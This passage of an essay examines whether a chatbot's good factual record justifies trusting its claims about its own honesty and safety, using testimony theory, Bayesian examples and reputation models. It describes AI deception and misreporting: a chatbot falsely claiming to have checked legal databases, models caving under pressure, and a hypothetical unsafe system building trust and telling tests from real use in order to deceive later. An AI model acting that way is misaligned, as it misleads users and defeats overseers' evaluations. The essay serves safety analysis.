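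*Anti-reductionists* such as Thomas Reid and C. A. J. Coady hold that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to. Reid, writing in the eighteenth century, thought that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe one another, and that they have some sense of when to be wary. If this default right covers chatbots, the user doesn't need forty correct answers to justify believing "I would never mislead you." The user may believe it unless they have a reason for doubt, which philosophers call a *defeater*.

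In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) gives an example of a defeater. You are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed, and you reasonably believe someone nearby who is describing the passing traffic, until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. Results like Blandfort and Pawar's are a similar defeater for a model's claims about its own conduct, because they suggest that the model was in no position to know. A user who has heard of these results loses the default right to believe such claims, though one who hasn't may keep it. Some anti-reductionists also require listeners to stay alert for defeaters, and an alert user could work out on their own that a chatbot built to mislead would give the same reply.

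The default right may not cover machines, since Reid's grounds for it concern human nature. Tyler Burge states a broader version, in which we are entitled to accept anything intelligible that is presented as true unless there are stronger reasons not to. Jennifer Lackey's example of an alien notebook counts against this version. Some aliens drop a notebook written in what looks like English, which records that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no reason to doubt this, yet believing it seems irrational, because she has no idea how such sentences relate to the facts when aliens write them. Users are in a similar position when a language model says "I would never," because they know how that phrase relates to conduct only when people use it.

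In Lackey's own hybrid view, the listener needs only enough evidence to make belief not irrational, but the speaker must in fact be reliable. Forty correct answers might well give a user enough evidence. But models predict their own behavior too poorly to be reliable about their conduct, so a user could be blameless in believing the reassurance and still not be justified.

*Assurance theorists*, including Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman, think that when a speaker tells someone something, she invites the listener to trust her and takes responsibility for the truth of what she says. They think accounts based on evidence miss this. An assurance counts only because the speaker meant it to, unlike a fingerprint, which is evidence whatever its owner intended. "I would never mislead you" is an almost pure assurance, because a person who says it offers little besides her word.

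Lackey objects that assurances seem to add nothing. Suppose your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and someone else who knows your friend as well as you do overhears. Your friend assured only you, but the other person seems just as justified in believing it. The objection is weaker when the statement is close to a promise. A person who says "I won't mislead you" gives herself a reason not to and risks her reputation if she does, so saying it can help make it true. Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, attribute the value of testimony to social norms of this kind, under which speakers lose standing if they are caught lying.

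A chatbot's reply doesn't seem to bind it in this way. The reply stays in the conversation and may influence what the model writes later, but the model loses no standing if it doesn't do what it said. In Mahajan and colleagues' test, models didn't reliably follow their own priorities even when a system prompt restated them.

### Where one domain ends and another begins

These arguments treat what a chatbot says about itself as a different domain from what it says about chemistry, and it is fair to ask why. Chemistry and contract law are different subjects too, yet someone who finds a chatbot good at one may reasonably expect it to be decent at the other. How much the forty answers support also depends on how one describes them. They support very little else if they are "answers about the boiling points of alcohols", but every claim the chatbot will ever make if they are "answers this chatbot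 gave me". Philosophers call a closely related difficulty the generality problem, and they have no agreed solution.

A workable approach is to group claims by how the source comes to make them. A domain is a class of claims over which a source is roughly equally reliable, which is likely when the same process produces the claims and the same kind of checking corrects them. A model learns both chemistry and law from informed writers, and its developers can test it in both fields against known answers. The important boundary is therefore between what a model could have learned from such writers and what it could not, such as facts about its own conduct.

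That boundary doesn't quite match the one between statements about the world and statements that begin with "I." The claim "I am a neural network trained on text" is true of every large language model and well documented, so it belongs with the factual answers. So does "I believe ethanol boils at about 78°C." The philosopher Gareth Evans observed that people settle whether they believe something by considering whether it is true rather than by looking inward. If a model has beliefs at all, it can presumably report them the same way, and the report would then be about as reliable as the factual answer behind it.

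Some statements about the outside world share the weakness of self-claims. For example, Blandfort and Pawar found that what models say about how AI agents in general behave is about as inaccurate as what they say about themselves. The word "I" is still a useful warning sign, because the self-claims people most want to rely on, those about honesty and safety, have this weakness.

The user who checks forty answers and then trusts the chatbot further is using what Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots* (2025), calls calibration. You test a source on the part of a subject that you know, and if it does well, you trust it on the part that you don't. Magnus argues that this works with an ordinary source because it would be a coincidence if the source's reliability ended just where your own knowledge did.

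His counterexample comes from ChatGPT in 2023. It could explain inductive risk well, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, but then go badly wrong about the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis," a label that only a handful of papers use for a related idea. In one answer it said the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Models have improved a great deal since, and they are now better calibrated on ordinary facts.

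Calibration still fails for claims about a model's own honesty, and here the coincidence that Magnus describes has a common cause. Hardly anyone has measured how often this model misleads people, so the user can't look up the figure and the model couldn't have learned it from its training text.

Goldman's *Experts* is mainly about a related problem, how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He defines an expert in a domain as someone who has substantially more true beliefs and fewer false ones about it than most people, and who can answer new questions in it. The novice can't assess the experts' claims directly but can weigh their arguments, credentials, track records and signs of bias, as well as whether other experts agree with them. Track records help because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only an expert can judge today, for example by watching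 for an eclipse on the predicted date.

Some self-claims eventually become checkable in this way, as the Replit assistant's did when Jason Lemkin tried the rollback. "I would never mislead you" is different because the user can never confirm it. The other kinds of evidence don't help much. A chatbot's arguments for its own honesty are more of its testimony. Other chatbots may agree with it, but Magnus points out that consulting several of them is little better than consulting one. The company that trained it has an interest in giving a reassuring answer.

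Goldman also discusses jurors, who can't observe the crime but can learn whether a witness was at the scene and how well she sees. The equivalent for a chatbot is to test whether its predictions about its own behavior come true. A record of those results would be direct evidence about the reassurance, while forty answers about chemistry are at most indirect evidence.

### Do speakers know themselves best?

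People's claims about themselves often need the least support. Fricker's friends were reliable about their own musical tastes even if they were unreliable about politics, and we believe someone who reports a headache without checking their track record. Philosophers call the presumption that speakers know their own minds better than others do *first-person authority*. If it held for chatbots, users could believe what chatbots say about themselves without relying on their factual record.

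Reid based the presumption on consciousness, which he thought made people certain of their present pains, doubts and beliefs. He distinguished consciousness from careful reflection on how the mind works, which he considered rare and difficult. Donald Davidson, in *First Person Authority* (1984), looked for a basis in language instead. To interpret anyone's speech, a listener has to assume that the speaker generally knows what her own words mean. If she sincerely says "Wagner died happy" and knows what she means, then she also knows what she believes. Her listener has to work out her meaning from evidence, and so can make mistakes that she can't. On this account, speakers' authority about their own beliefs doesn't depend on a special power of looking inward.

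Neither argument covers a claim like "I would never mislead you," which predicts conduct in situations that haven't arisen yet. Reid's certainty extends only to what is in the mind at the moment, and Davidson's argument only to beliefs and similar attitudes. People who predict their own conduct rely on memory, resolve and a flattering self-image, and their friends may be better judges.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often don't know why they do things. In one study they describe, shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position when explaining the choice, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

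Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their own behavior often draw on common beliefs about what makes people act and report whatever cause seems plausible. They supported this by comparing participants with observers who knew only a description of the situation. The observers' guesses about what had influenced the participants closely resembled the participants' own reports. Blandfort and Pawar's comparison with AI agents in general uses the same logic.

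Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that people know a great deal about what they are attending to, feeling and intending. Critics have added that the shoppers may have been right that they chose the last pair because it seemed better made, if its position made it seem so. People can therefore remain authorities on their present states even if they are less so on the causes of what they do.

Experiments on introspection have not yet established that models can reliably report their own states. Models sometimes detect that a state has been altered, but occasional success is too little to justify presuming that their self-reports are true, since a presumption lets the listener skip the checking. People can reasonably presume this of each other because they know from experience how having a headache leads to saying so, and they have seen other people's reports borne out many times. A language model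 learned the same sentences from people who could speak with authority about their own states, but learning those sentences doesn't give the model that authority about itself.

Davidson's argument may apply better to chatbots, because anyone who reads a chatbot's reply has to assume that its words mean roughly what they usually mean. At most, this would make a model an authority on what it believes, and its reports of those beliefs were already about as reliable as its factual answers.

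### Asking a source to vouch for itself

Reid wrote in 1785 that using reasoning to prove that human reason is trustworthy is as absurd as trying to settle whether a man is honest by asking him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that the question is useless because the man would say yes whether he was honest or not.

In *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, Barnett (2013) illustrates the procedure with an island where knights answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves answer every one incorrectly, and fools answer at random. Raymond, a visitor, asks an islander, "Are you a knight?" The islander says yes, and Raymond believes him. But a knave would also have said yes, so the answer only makes it somewhat less likely that the islander is a fool. Raymond should have asked whether two and two make four, because a knave would have said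 no.

On this island, forty correct answers about arithmetic would justify believing an islander about himself. A knave would have got the first question wrong, and a fool would have had about one chance in a trillion of getting all forty right. The inference works because, in the puzzle, each islander is equally reliable on every subject. Users who trust what a chatbot says about itself because they trust it on facts are assuming that the same is true of chatbots.

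*Bootstrapping* is a less direct way of using a source's own claims as evidence that it is reliable. In an example that Barnett takes from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, Roxanne doesn't know whether her car's fuel gauge works and has no other way to tell how much fuel she has. On the first day the gauge reads "full," so she believes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. After ten days of this, she has recorded ten correct readings and concludes that the gauge is reliable, even though she would have recorded ten correct readings from a broken gauge too.

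Users do this when they let a chatbot confirm its own work. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers who had cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Magnus recounts that one of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked and that they were in legal databases. It had no way of consulting any databases. Someone who asks "Are you sure?" after every answer and counts each yes as a confirmation is doing what Roxanne did. Someone who decides that a chatbot is candid because it often admits its limits, without checking whether it has those limits, is doing the same.

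Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that bootstrapping is a problem for any theory on which a source can provide knowledge before one has reason to think it reliable. Anti-reductionism about testimony is such a theory. Suppose Roxanne is entitled to believe the gauge by default. She sees that it reads "full" and justifiably believes that the tank is full, so it seems she may conclude that the reading was correct. Ten correct readings then support the conclusion that the gauge is reliable. Although every step looks sound, the procedure plainly gives her no evidence that the gauge is reliable.

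An anti-reductionist therefore has to reject one of the steps, and Barnett argues that rejecting any of them has implausible consequences. For example, it is hard to see how Roxanne could justifiably believe that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full while remaining undecided about whether the gauge is right. Barnett instead rejects the starting point, arguing that nobody should trust a source without prior reason to think it reliable. If he is right, asking a source about its own reliability involves no special mistake, and Raymond went wrong by trusting an islander about anything without such a reason.

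If reliability varies by domain, this diagnosis does not support believing the chatbot about its own honesty. The user's forty checks give prior reason to trust its factual answers, but not what it says about its conduct. On that subject it is as unverified as Roxanne's gauge. If independent tests had shown that a model's predictions of its own behavior usually come true, a user could ask it about its honesty without circularity.

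Some philosophers defend certain circular arguments. William Alston held that we cannot show that our basic sources of belief are reliable without relying on them, and James Van Cleve argues that we may have to accept some circularity to avoid an implausible skepticism. Bondy examines defenses by Alston and Michael Bergmann and finds important difficulties in both. Even a successful defense would not help the chatbot's user. It would excuse circularity where people have no other evidence, as with perception, but researchers can observe a model's behavior without asking the model anything.

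### Does a chatbot testify at all?

Many philosophers deny that a chatbot's output is testimony. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds that this denial assumes a testifier must intend to convey something, be answerable as a rational and responsible agent, and be a suitable object of trust. Fricker, for example, calls automated announcements at railway stations "fake testimony," although she grants that travelers can learn from them.

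Freiman agrees that machines lack these features. He proposes the term "AI-testimony" for statements that an AI generates and delivers without direct human involvement and that listeners experience much as they would human speech. He holds the people and institutions behind the system responsible for such statements, though he concedes that responsibility is hard to divide among so many.

Trusting a system because its company is answerable for what it says works fairly well for factual answers, since the company can test their accuracy and vouch for it. It works less well when the system says "I would never mislead you." If the company is answerable for that claim, it amounts to something like "we have built this system so that it will never mislead you," and the company may never have promised that. OpenAI, for example, has not, since its Model Spec lets explicit instructions override honesty.

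Álvarez and Espinosa reject even the weaker label "quasi-testimony," because they think testimony makes sense only within human social norms. They cite Bernard Williams, who argued that a machine whose statements depart from its internal states has merely broken down, whereas a person in that position may be lying. If Williams is right, a chatbot that says "I would never lie to you" is telling the truth, but only because it is incapable of lying. It can still mislead people, as a faulty thermometer can.

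Pritchard (2026) argues in *Generative AI is untrustworthy* that chatbots don't meet even the standard for trusting objects. He accepts that they are reliable, meaning their answers are very probably true, but argues that they lack *safety*. An outcome is safe if it could not easily have been otherwise. A parachute that opens 99 percent of the time but nearly fails on every jump is reliable but unsafe, and a sensible person wouldn't trust it.

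He argues that knowledge also requires safety. Someone who believes that a lottery ticket has lost because the odds are long is almost certainly right but doesn't know that it lost, while someone who reads the result in a respected newspaper does. On his account, chatbots are indifferent to truth and can easily produce falsehoods, so simply trusting them can't yield knowledge. Users can still gain knowledge with a chatbot's help if they check its answers independently.

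If Pritchard is right, trust in a model's factual answers is already misplaced, even before it carries over to what the model says about itself. But models sometimes inventing things doesn't show that their answer about ethanol was nearly wrong. Rewording a question is one way to test how fragile the answer is. In *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, Jacomy and Borra (2024) asked several models from 2023 for the birth dates of 128 people, using 32 slightly different wordings for each. GPT-4 was right 54.4 percent of the time overall and 90.8 percent when all 32 answers agreed. Models answered more consistently about famous people. Fragility therefore depends on the question, and a user who checks widely reported facts is probably sampling the less fragile answers.

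Pritchard also sees chatbots' readiness to retract false statements as evidence that they were indifferent to the truth all along. But models also retract correct answers under pressure, so the retractions may reflect a trained habit of giving in.

Rewording the question is a poor test of a model's reassurance, because a model can be consistently wrong. In Jacomy and Borra's study, the small model Falcon-7B gave perfectly consistent dates for 20 people but was right about only one. A reassurance can also pass Pritchard's test without giving the user knowledge. If a model is firmly honest, a user who believes its claim to be honest has a true belief that could not easily have been false. But the user would have believed the same thing if the model had been dishonest. Philosophers call such a belief *insensitive*, and Robert Nozick argued that an insensitive belief can't be knowledge. Asking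 a man whether he is honest, as in Reid's example, has the same flaw.

Much of this dispute depends on whether models have beliefs and intentions. Magnus assumes that they have no beliefs in the usual sense, so they lack the knowledge and sincerity that trust in a speaker normally requires. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, also presumes that current systems lack mental states, though he notes that some philosophers are more optimistic. He suggests treating an AI as if it were a person giving testimony to decide when to rely on it, much as scientists reason with scientific models they know to be inexact. This approach works only to the extent that the AI resembles a person giving testimony, and the resemblance is weak for claims about itself, since listeners presume that people know their own minds.

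Proof that models have beliefs and intentions would only partly justify the reassurance. A sincere person can still misjudge her own conduct, and the same would be true of models that predict their own behavior poorly.

In *Taking It Not at Face Value*, Iizuka (2024) focuses on what users do with chatbots' output rather than on what chatbots are. A user can take a statement at face value, as we do with a person's testimony, or interpret it, as we do with an instrument's reading. For example, someone who sees a clock reading 1:55:06 sensibly interprets it as meaning about five to two.

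He also shows that a careful listener can form mostly true beliefs from a mediocre source. Suppose the source is right with probability *a*, and the listener correctly tells a true statement from a false one with probability *b*. The chance that a statement she accepts is true is then

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

With *a* at 0.6 and *b* at 0.9, this comes to 93 percent. People can often filter factual answers this way, because they know something about the subject or notice when a claim is absurd. Most users have no such way to check what a chatbot says about its own honesty, so their *b* is about 0.5, a coin toss, and the formula reduces to *a*. However carefully they think about the reply, their belief is no more likely to be true than the chatbot's claims of that kind are in general.

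Even if users don't believe what a model says about itself, they can treat it like an instrument reading and infer what produced it. For example, the reply "I would never mislead you" is some evidence of how the developer wanted the model to describe itself.

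## How much should a good factual record raise confidence in a self-claim?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes it possible to calculate how far a reply like "I am safe" should move a user, and how far forty checked answers should. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

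new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change confidence in the hypothesis.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and treats a chatbot as either safe or unsafe. Suppose a user is 80 percent confident that a chatbot is safe, which is odds of 4 to 1. When asked, safe chatbots answer "I am safe" 99 percent of the time and unsafe ones 95 percent of the time, because developers train both kinds to describe themselves in much the same way. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, so hearing "I am safe" raises the odds to about 4.17 to 1 and the user's confidence to about 81 percent.

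Now suppose the user treats the claim as one more answer from a source that is right 95 percent of the time. Such a source would say "I am safe" 95 percent of the time if that were true and 5 percent of the time if it were false. The first rate is 19 times the second, so the user's confidence rises to about 0.99. Nearly all of the difference comes from the assumed rate at which unsafe systems claim to be safe, which cannot be established by checking answers about chemistry. Even if unsafe systems made the claim just half the time, the user's confidence should rise only to 0.89.

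The forty checks are separate evidence. If safe and unsafe systems answer factual questions equally well, the checks have a ratio of 1 and the user should stay at 0.80. Suppose instead that safe systems are right 95 percent of the time and unsafe ones 93 percent, and that the user found 38 of the 40 answers correct. The ratio is

(0.95/0.93)<sup>38</sup> × (0.05/0.07)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 1.15,

which takes confidence to about 0.82. Each correct answer multiplies the odds by about 1.02 and each error by about 0.71, so it takes roughly sixteen correct answers to make up for one error.

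| Evidence (all figures invented) | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot says "I am safe" | 1.04 | 0.81 |
| The chatbot says "I am not safe" | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 38 of 40 answers correct, if both kinds of system are equally accurate | 1 | 0.80 |
| 38 of 40 answers correct, if accuracies are 95 and 93 percent | 1.15 | 0.82 |
| That record and "I am safe" together | 1.19 | 0.83 |
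| "I am safe," mistaken for an ordinary factual answer | 19 | 0.99 |

The combined figure assumes that the record and the claim are independent within each group, safe and unsafe. The second row shows why an admission deserves more attention than a reassurance. Few systems of either kind make an admission, but in this example unsafe systems do so five times as often as safe ones.

A longer factual record can raise confidence only so far when accuracy varies among safe systems and among unsafe ones, as it would in practice. If every safe system were exactly 95 percent accurate and every unsafe one exactly 93 percent, 380 correct answers out of 400 would raise confidence to 0.94. But if accuracies in each group followed a bell curve around those averages, with a standard deviation of 2 points, knowing for certain that a system was 95 percent accurate would justify a confidence of only 0.87.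 More factual questions could not raise it further, because they would only confirm the 95 percent.

### The slope between facts and self-claims

In the example, the record supports the conclusion that the chatbot is safe whether or not the chatbot says so. The record would make the chatbot's own claim to be safe stronger evidence only if systems that are more accurate about the world were also more accurate about themselves.

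How much more depends on how the two kinds of accuracy vary together from one system to another. If the relationship is roughly a straight line, the expected reliability of a system's self-claims is

*m*<sub>self</sub> + *b*(*f* − *m*<sub>fact</sub>), where *b* = *r* × *s*<sub>self</sub>/*s*<sub>fact</sub>.

Here *f* is the system's factual accuracy, each *m* is an average across systems, each *s* is a standard deviation, and *r* is the correlation between factual accuracy and accuracy on self-claims. The slope *b* is the expected increase in accuracy on self-claims, in points, for each extra point of factual accuracy.

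To take invented numbers again, suppose factual accuracy averages 94 percent with a standard deviation of 3 points, while self-claims are right 60 percent of the time with a standard deviation of 15. With a correlation of 0.2, the slope is 1, so a system that gets 97 percent of facts right should get about 63 percent of self-claims right. Even a perfect correlation would raise that only to 75 percent. Someone who expects 97 percent on both has the wrong starting point, and no plausible slope would correct it. The estimate has to start from the average reliability of self-claims, which may be low.

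A user also has to estimate a system's accuracy from a sample of its answers. With these numbers, chance accounts for about three fifths of the variation in scores on forty questions. A user who found 39 of 40 answers correct should therefore expect the self-claims to be right about 61 percent of the time, which is almost what the user would expect without knowing the system's record.

How much a good factual record should raise confidence in a self-claim also depends on which systems are being compared. Across all programs presented as assistants, it could raise confidence a fair amount, because a careless or dishonest maker's system is likely to do badly on both factual answers and self-claims. Nearly all the leading companies' models do well on questions a layperson can check, so a good record barely distinguishes one from another. The closest thing to a measurement of this relationship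 is Blandfort and Pawar's finding that frontier models, which presumably know more facts, were not clearly better than smaller ones at predicting their own conduct. A good record could even be a reason for less confidence if the more capable unsafe systems were also better at sounding safe.

### Should a rational user start afresh with each task?

The slope rule conflicts with an assumption in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), an experiment in which people worked with a simulated assistant on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. The researchers assumed that rational users "would reset their beliefs" at the start of each new task, so that confidence at the end of one task would not predict confidence at the start of the next. Participants carried over three or four of every ten points of confidence, which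 the researchers count as a departure from rationality.

They expected a reset because such systems perform differently on different tasks, which is true but doesn't make the carryover irrational. Some exams are harder than others, yet a student who does unexpectedly well on one hard exam is still likely to do well on the next. Resetting is right only if an assistant that is better than expected at grammar is no more likely than any other to be good at travel planning. A participant who thought the two abilities varied about equally across assistants, with a correlation of 0.3, should have raised their estimate of the assistant's travel planning by three points for every ten they raised their estimate of its grammar.

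Biswas and colleagues fixed the assistant's accuracy at 30 percent for grammar, 60 percent for travel and 90 percent for pictures, and put the tasks in random order. Someone who knew those three levels, but not which task had which, should have expected an average of 45 percent after a task at 90 percent, and 75 percent after a task at 30 percent. The right carryover for that person was therefore negative, so they should not have reset their trust between tasks either.

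The experiment shows that people carry beliefs over from one task to another, but not that they do so too much. To test for that, researchers could tell participants that a separate lottery sets the accuracy of each task, so that any carryover would be a mistake. Or they could measure how strongly real assistants' accuracy on one task predicts their accuracy on another, and compare people's carryover with that. Similarly, a user who believes a chatbot's account of itself slightly more because of its factual record may be reasoning well. The mistake would be raising their confidence from 0.80 to 0.99 when the evidence supports 0.83.

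### When a good record is an investment

So far the example has treated a system's accuracy as a fixed trait, like a thermometer's. But a source with its own aims might be accurate now in order to be believed later. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studied a listener who must decide whether to trust a speaker whose motives are uncertain. The speaker may be a friend, who tells the truth, or an enemy, whose interests are opposed to the listener's, and the listener can learn which only from what the speaker does.

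An enemy loses something by telling the truth, because accurate information helps the listener. But Sobel describes how an enemy can still gain from telling the truth when little is at stake, because each true report builds trust that the enemy can exploit when a great deal is at stake. In the simplest case, where the speaker always knows the truth, the first lie exposes the enemy, so the enemy does best to save it for an occasion that is worth losing all future influence.

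How much a truthful record should raise confidence depends on how often enemies lie about small things. Suppose a listener is 80 percent confident that a speaker is a friend and then hears ten true reports. If enemies lie about half the time on every subject, the speaker is almost certainly a friend. If enemies tell the truth about small matters 90 percent of the time, the listener's confidence should rise to 92 percent, and if they always do, it should stay at 80 percent. The easiest listener to deceive is one who wrongly assumes that enemies lie equally often about everything.

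Not every enemy will save its lies for the most important question, though. If they all did, a sensible listener would be on guard when it came, and some enemies would do better to lie earlier. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) sums up this line of work by saying that a bad advisor sometimes tells the truth to build a reputation and sometimes exploits that reputation by lying. A good record is therefore some evidence that an advisor is a friend, but it is least reliable as a guide to honesty when an enemy would gain most from lying.

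Honest mistakes make it harder for a listener to detect a dishonest speaker. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended the model to speakers with imperfect information, such as market commentators. Since honest commentators are sometimes wrong too, a false report no longer proves bad intent, and an opportunist can mislead investors repeatedly without being fully found out. Similarly, the two wrong answers among a chatbot's forty could be honest mistakes or attempts to mislead.

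Concern for reputation can also make an honest speaker's statements uninformative. Morris imagines a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, the policy maker she advises may take her for a racist and discount her advice on everything else. If she cares enough about her future influence, she will recommend affirmative action whatever she thinks, so her recommendation will carry no information. An AI system's claim to be safe is close to this extreme. Good and bad systems both say they are safe, so a listener learns almost nothing from the claim, even when a good system makes it.

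Starting with small questions and moving gradually to larger ones might offer a user some protection against being misled. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) found that raising the stakes over time can keep a relationship honest, because a biased party behaves well now to protect something larger later. The greater the possible conflict of interest, the smaller the stakes should be at first and the faster they should grow. In the paper's model the listener has the hidden bias, so the result doesn't transfer directly to a user and a chatbot. In either case, the incentive would weaken toward the end, since a party with nothing left to protect has no reason to keep behaving well.

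Much of this argument holds even if nobody intends to deceive. The enemy's true reports are weak evidence because friends and enemies behave alike on small questions. Training weakens the evidence from an AI system's factual record in the same way, by making good and bad systems behave alike on factual questions. Developers can check answers to these questions and reward the correct ones, so a system that would behave badly elsewhere still learns to answer them well. For example, a model that abandons correct answers under pressure can have a perfect record with a user who never pushes back.

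A strategic deceiver lies when lying helps it most, while a system that is merely flawed fails wherever its training didn't reach, which could be on a trivial question or an important one. Testing a wide range of situations will therefore tend to uncover unintended flaws, but it will uncover a strategic deceiver only if the deceiver can't tell the tests from real use.

### When reputation rightly spreads

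Economists who study brands view spillover more favorably. Selling different products under one name is called *umbrella branding*, and buyers are often right to judge a new product by the old one. Cabral, in *Stretching firm and brand reputation*, gives the example of Canon, which was already known for its cameras when it began selling photocopiers in the mid-1970s. Making a good photocopier takes skills similar to making a good camera, so buyers had reason to expect Canon's photocopiers to be about as good as its cameras.

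Cabral assumes that each firm has a single level of quality for everything it sells. Under the slope rule, this is a perfect correlation with equal spreads, so the slope is 1 and only the noise in buyers' experience weakens the inference. In one version of his model, quality varies between firms as much as a product's performance varies around its firm's quality. A camera that performs ten points above average should then raise buyers' expectations of the firm's photocopier by five points, before they consider the firm's decision to sell both under the same name.

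A camera maker's decision to put its name on a photocopier is also evidence of the firm's quality. If the photocopier fails, the cameras lose some of their reputation, so a firm that knows its quality is high has less to fear from sharing the name. Cabral focuses on an equilibrium in which, among firms with the same reputation, only those above some quality threshold share the name, and buyers are right to think better of them. But when the new product matters much more to profits than the old one, firms share the name whenever their reputation is good enough to be worth exploiting.

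A shared name reassures buyers only if they will find out how the second product performs. In Cabral's model, a high-quality firm gains more than a low-quality one from sharing its name only because it expects the new product to do well and improve the firm's reputation. If buyers could never judge the photocopier, good and bad firms would gain equally from putting the name on it, and buyers would learn nothing about quality from the name beyond what the cameras had already shown. Users are in a similar position with a chatbot's claim that it never misleads. If the claim is false, most users won't find out, and the reputation of the chatbot's factual answers won't suffer.

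Firms can also use a shared name to link otherwise unrelated products. Miklós-Thal (2012), in *Linking reputations through umbrella branding*, finds that a shared name can credibly signal that the products' qualities are positively correlated, but "cannot certify high quality." *Umbrella Branding and the Provision of Quality* adds that, if buyers don't punish a firm for other people's bad experiences, the link is meaningless unless some of the same people might buy both products. Chatbots easily meet this condition, since the same person usually asks the factual questions and reads the self-claims. But a shared name is a signal only if the firm could have chosen separate ones. Every chatbot gives factual answers and describes itself in the same voice, so users can't infer from that voice that the maker was willing to let errors in one damage the reputation of the other.

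Canon's case also depended on the skills being similar. Making a model accurate on questions with known answers is a different skill from making it honest in every situation, and a company may be excellent at the first while still learning the second.

### If one training process shapes both

The best argument for extending trust from an AI system's factual answers to its self-claims is that the same training produces both its accuracy and its character. If that training works by strengthening one of the many characters a model could play, a habit of giving true answers may come with a habit of dealing honestly with people. A good factual record would then be evidence of good character as well as knowledge.

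Vaugrante and colleagues found evidence for this when they trained models on false trivia. The training examples contained no threats or dangerous advice, yet the models' average harmfulness rose about tenfold. Their stated preferences also changed. Researchers scored how often the models chose a harmful option over a harmless one in hypothetical situations, on a scale from 0 to 1. The original models scored 0, and the models trained on false trivia scored 0.92.

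Retraining on the correct answers largely restored the biggest model, lowering its harmfulness from 0.80 to 0.18, as the common-cause argument would predict. But the two smaller models stayed fairly harmful, so training a model to answer correctly doesn't guarantee good character. The insecure-code models had become harmful without learning any false trivia, so harmful character can evidently arise in ways that a check of factual answers wouldn't necessarily reveal.

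This makes a bad record more informative than a good one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 percent of unsafe systems have a fault that also ruins their factual answers, and that 1 percent of safe systems answer badly for reasons unrelated to safety. If someone's initial confidence that a system is safe is 0.80, a bad record should lower it to about 0.29, while a good record should raise it only to about 0.81, because 90 percent of unsafe systems also have good records.

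The kind of error also matters. If a small model gets dates wrong because it never learned them, its mistakes are weak evidence about its character. The trivia models had learned to give false answers routinely, which is closer to lying. A confident wrong answer to a question the chatbot has just answered correctly is more worrying than frequent errors on obscure subjects, although even then the cause may be chance or a change in wording.

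Few users will encounter a chatbot whose factual answers are as bad as that training was designed to make them, because a company would probably notice the problem before releasing it. A user who gets forty correct answers learns that the chatbot doesn't have this problem, but could have guessed that from its release.

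## Do people carry trust from one kind of task to another?

Forty correct answers should make a user only slightly more confident in what a chatbot says about itself, but only experiments can show how much more confident users actually become. Nearly all the relevant experiments test the more basic question of whether trust in a source on one kind of task changes trust in it on another. It usually does, more so when the tasks look alike, but the effect of experience itself may be only a few points out of a hundred. Researchers have also mostly studied how trust is lost, and evidence that one failure makes people doubt everything else a system does doesn't establish that a run of successes makes them believe the rest.

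### Halo effects in judgments of people

The oldest evidence is about how people judge other people. In *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920), the psychologist Edward Thorndike examined army officers' ratings of their subordinates' physique, intelligence, leadership and character. Officers who rated a man highly on one quality tended to rate him highly on the rest. Ratings of physique correlated at 0.31 with ratings of intelligence and at 0.39 with ratings of leadership. Thorndike thought these correlations were too high to reflect the men's actual qualities, and concluded that the officers' general impression of each man had influenced the separate ratings. Letting a good impression of one trait raise one's judgment of unrelated traits is now called the *halo effect*.

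Thorndike had to guess how closely the real qualities went together, and perhaps fit men did make better leaders. Nisbett and Wilson, who also ran the stocking study, avoided this problem in *The Halo Effect* (1977) by having students judge a single man. Each of 118 students watched one of two filmed interviews with a college lecturer who spoke English with a European accent. He was warm in one and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm interview found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold one found them irritating. His mannerisms may have differed a little between the films, but his face and accent were the same.

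The students denied that liking or disliking the lecturer had affected their ratings. Those who saw the cold interview thought his accent and looks had made them dislike him, rather than the reverse. Asking chatbot users whether good answers had made them think the chatbot was more honest might be just as misleading. Experimenters have to vary the quality of the answers and see whether users' opinion of the chatbot's honesty changes.

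Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, ran such an experiment on advice. American participants tried to learn which colored shapes were "blaps." No rule determined which shapes were blaps, so participants could do no better than chance and had a reason to want help. They saw answers from four sources, which they believed were earlier participants but were really programs. Two sources agreed with the participant on 80 percent of political statements and two on 20 percent. Within each pair, one source was correct on 80 percent of the shapes and the other on 50 percent. Participants then judged new shapes, expecting a bonus for doing well, and each time chose which of two sources to consult.

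| Source | Rated skill at shapes, out of 100 (first and second experiment) | Share of choices (first and second experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, 80 percent accurate | 75 and 72 | 33% and 33% |
| Like-minded, 50 percent accurate | 69 and 67 | 30% and 27% |
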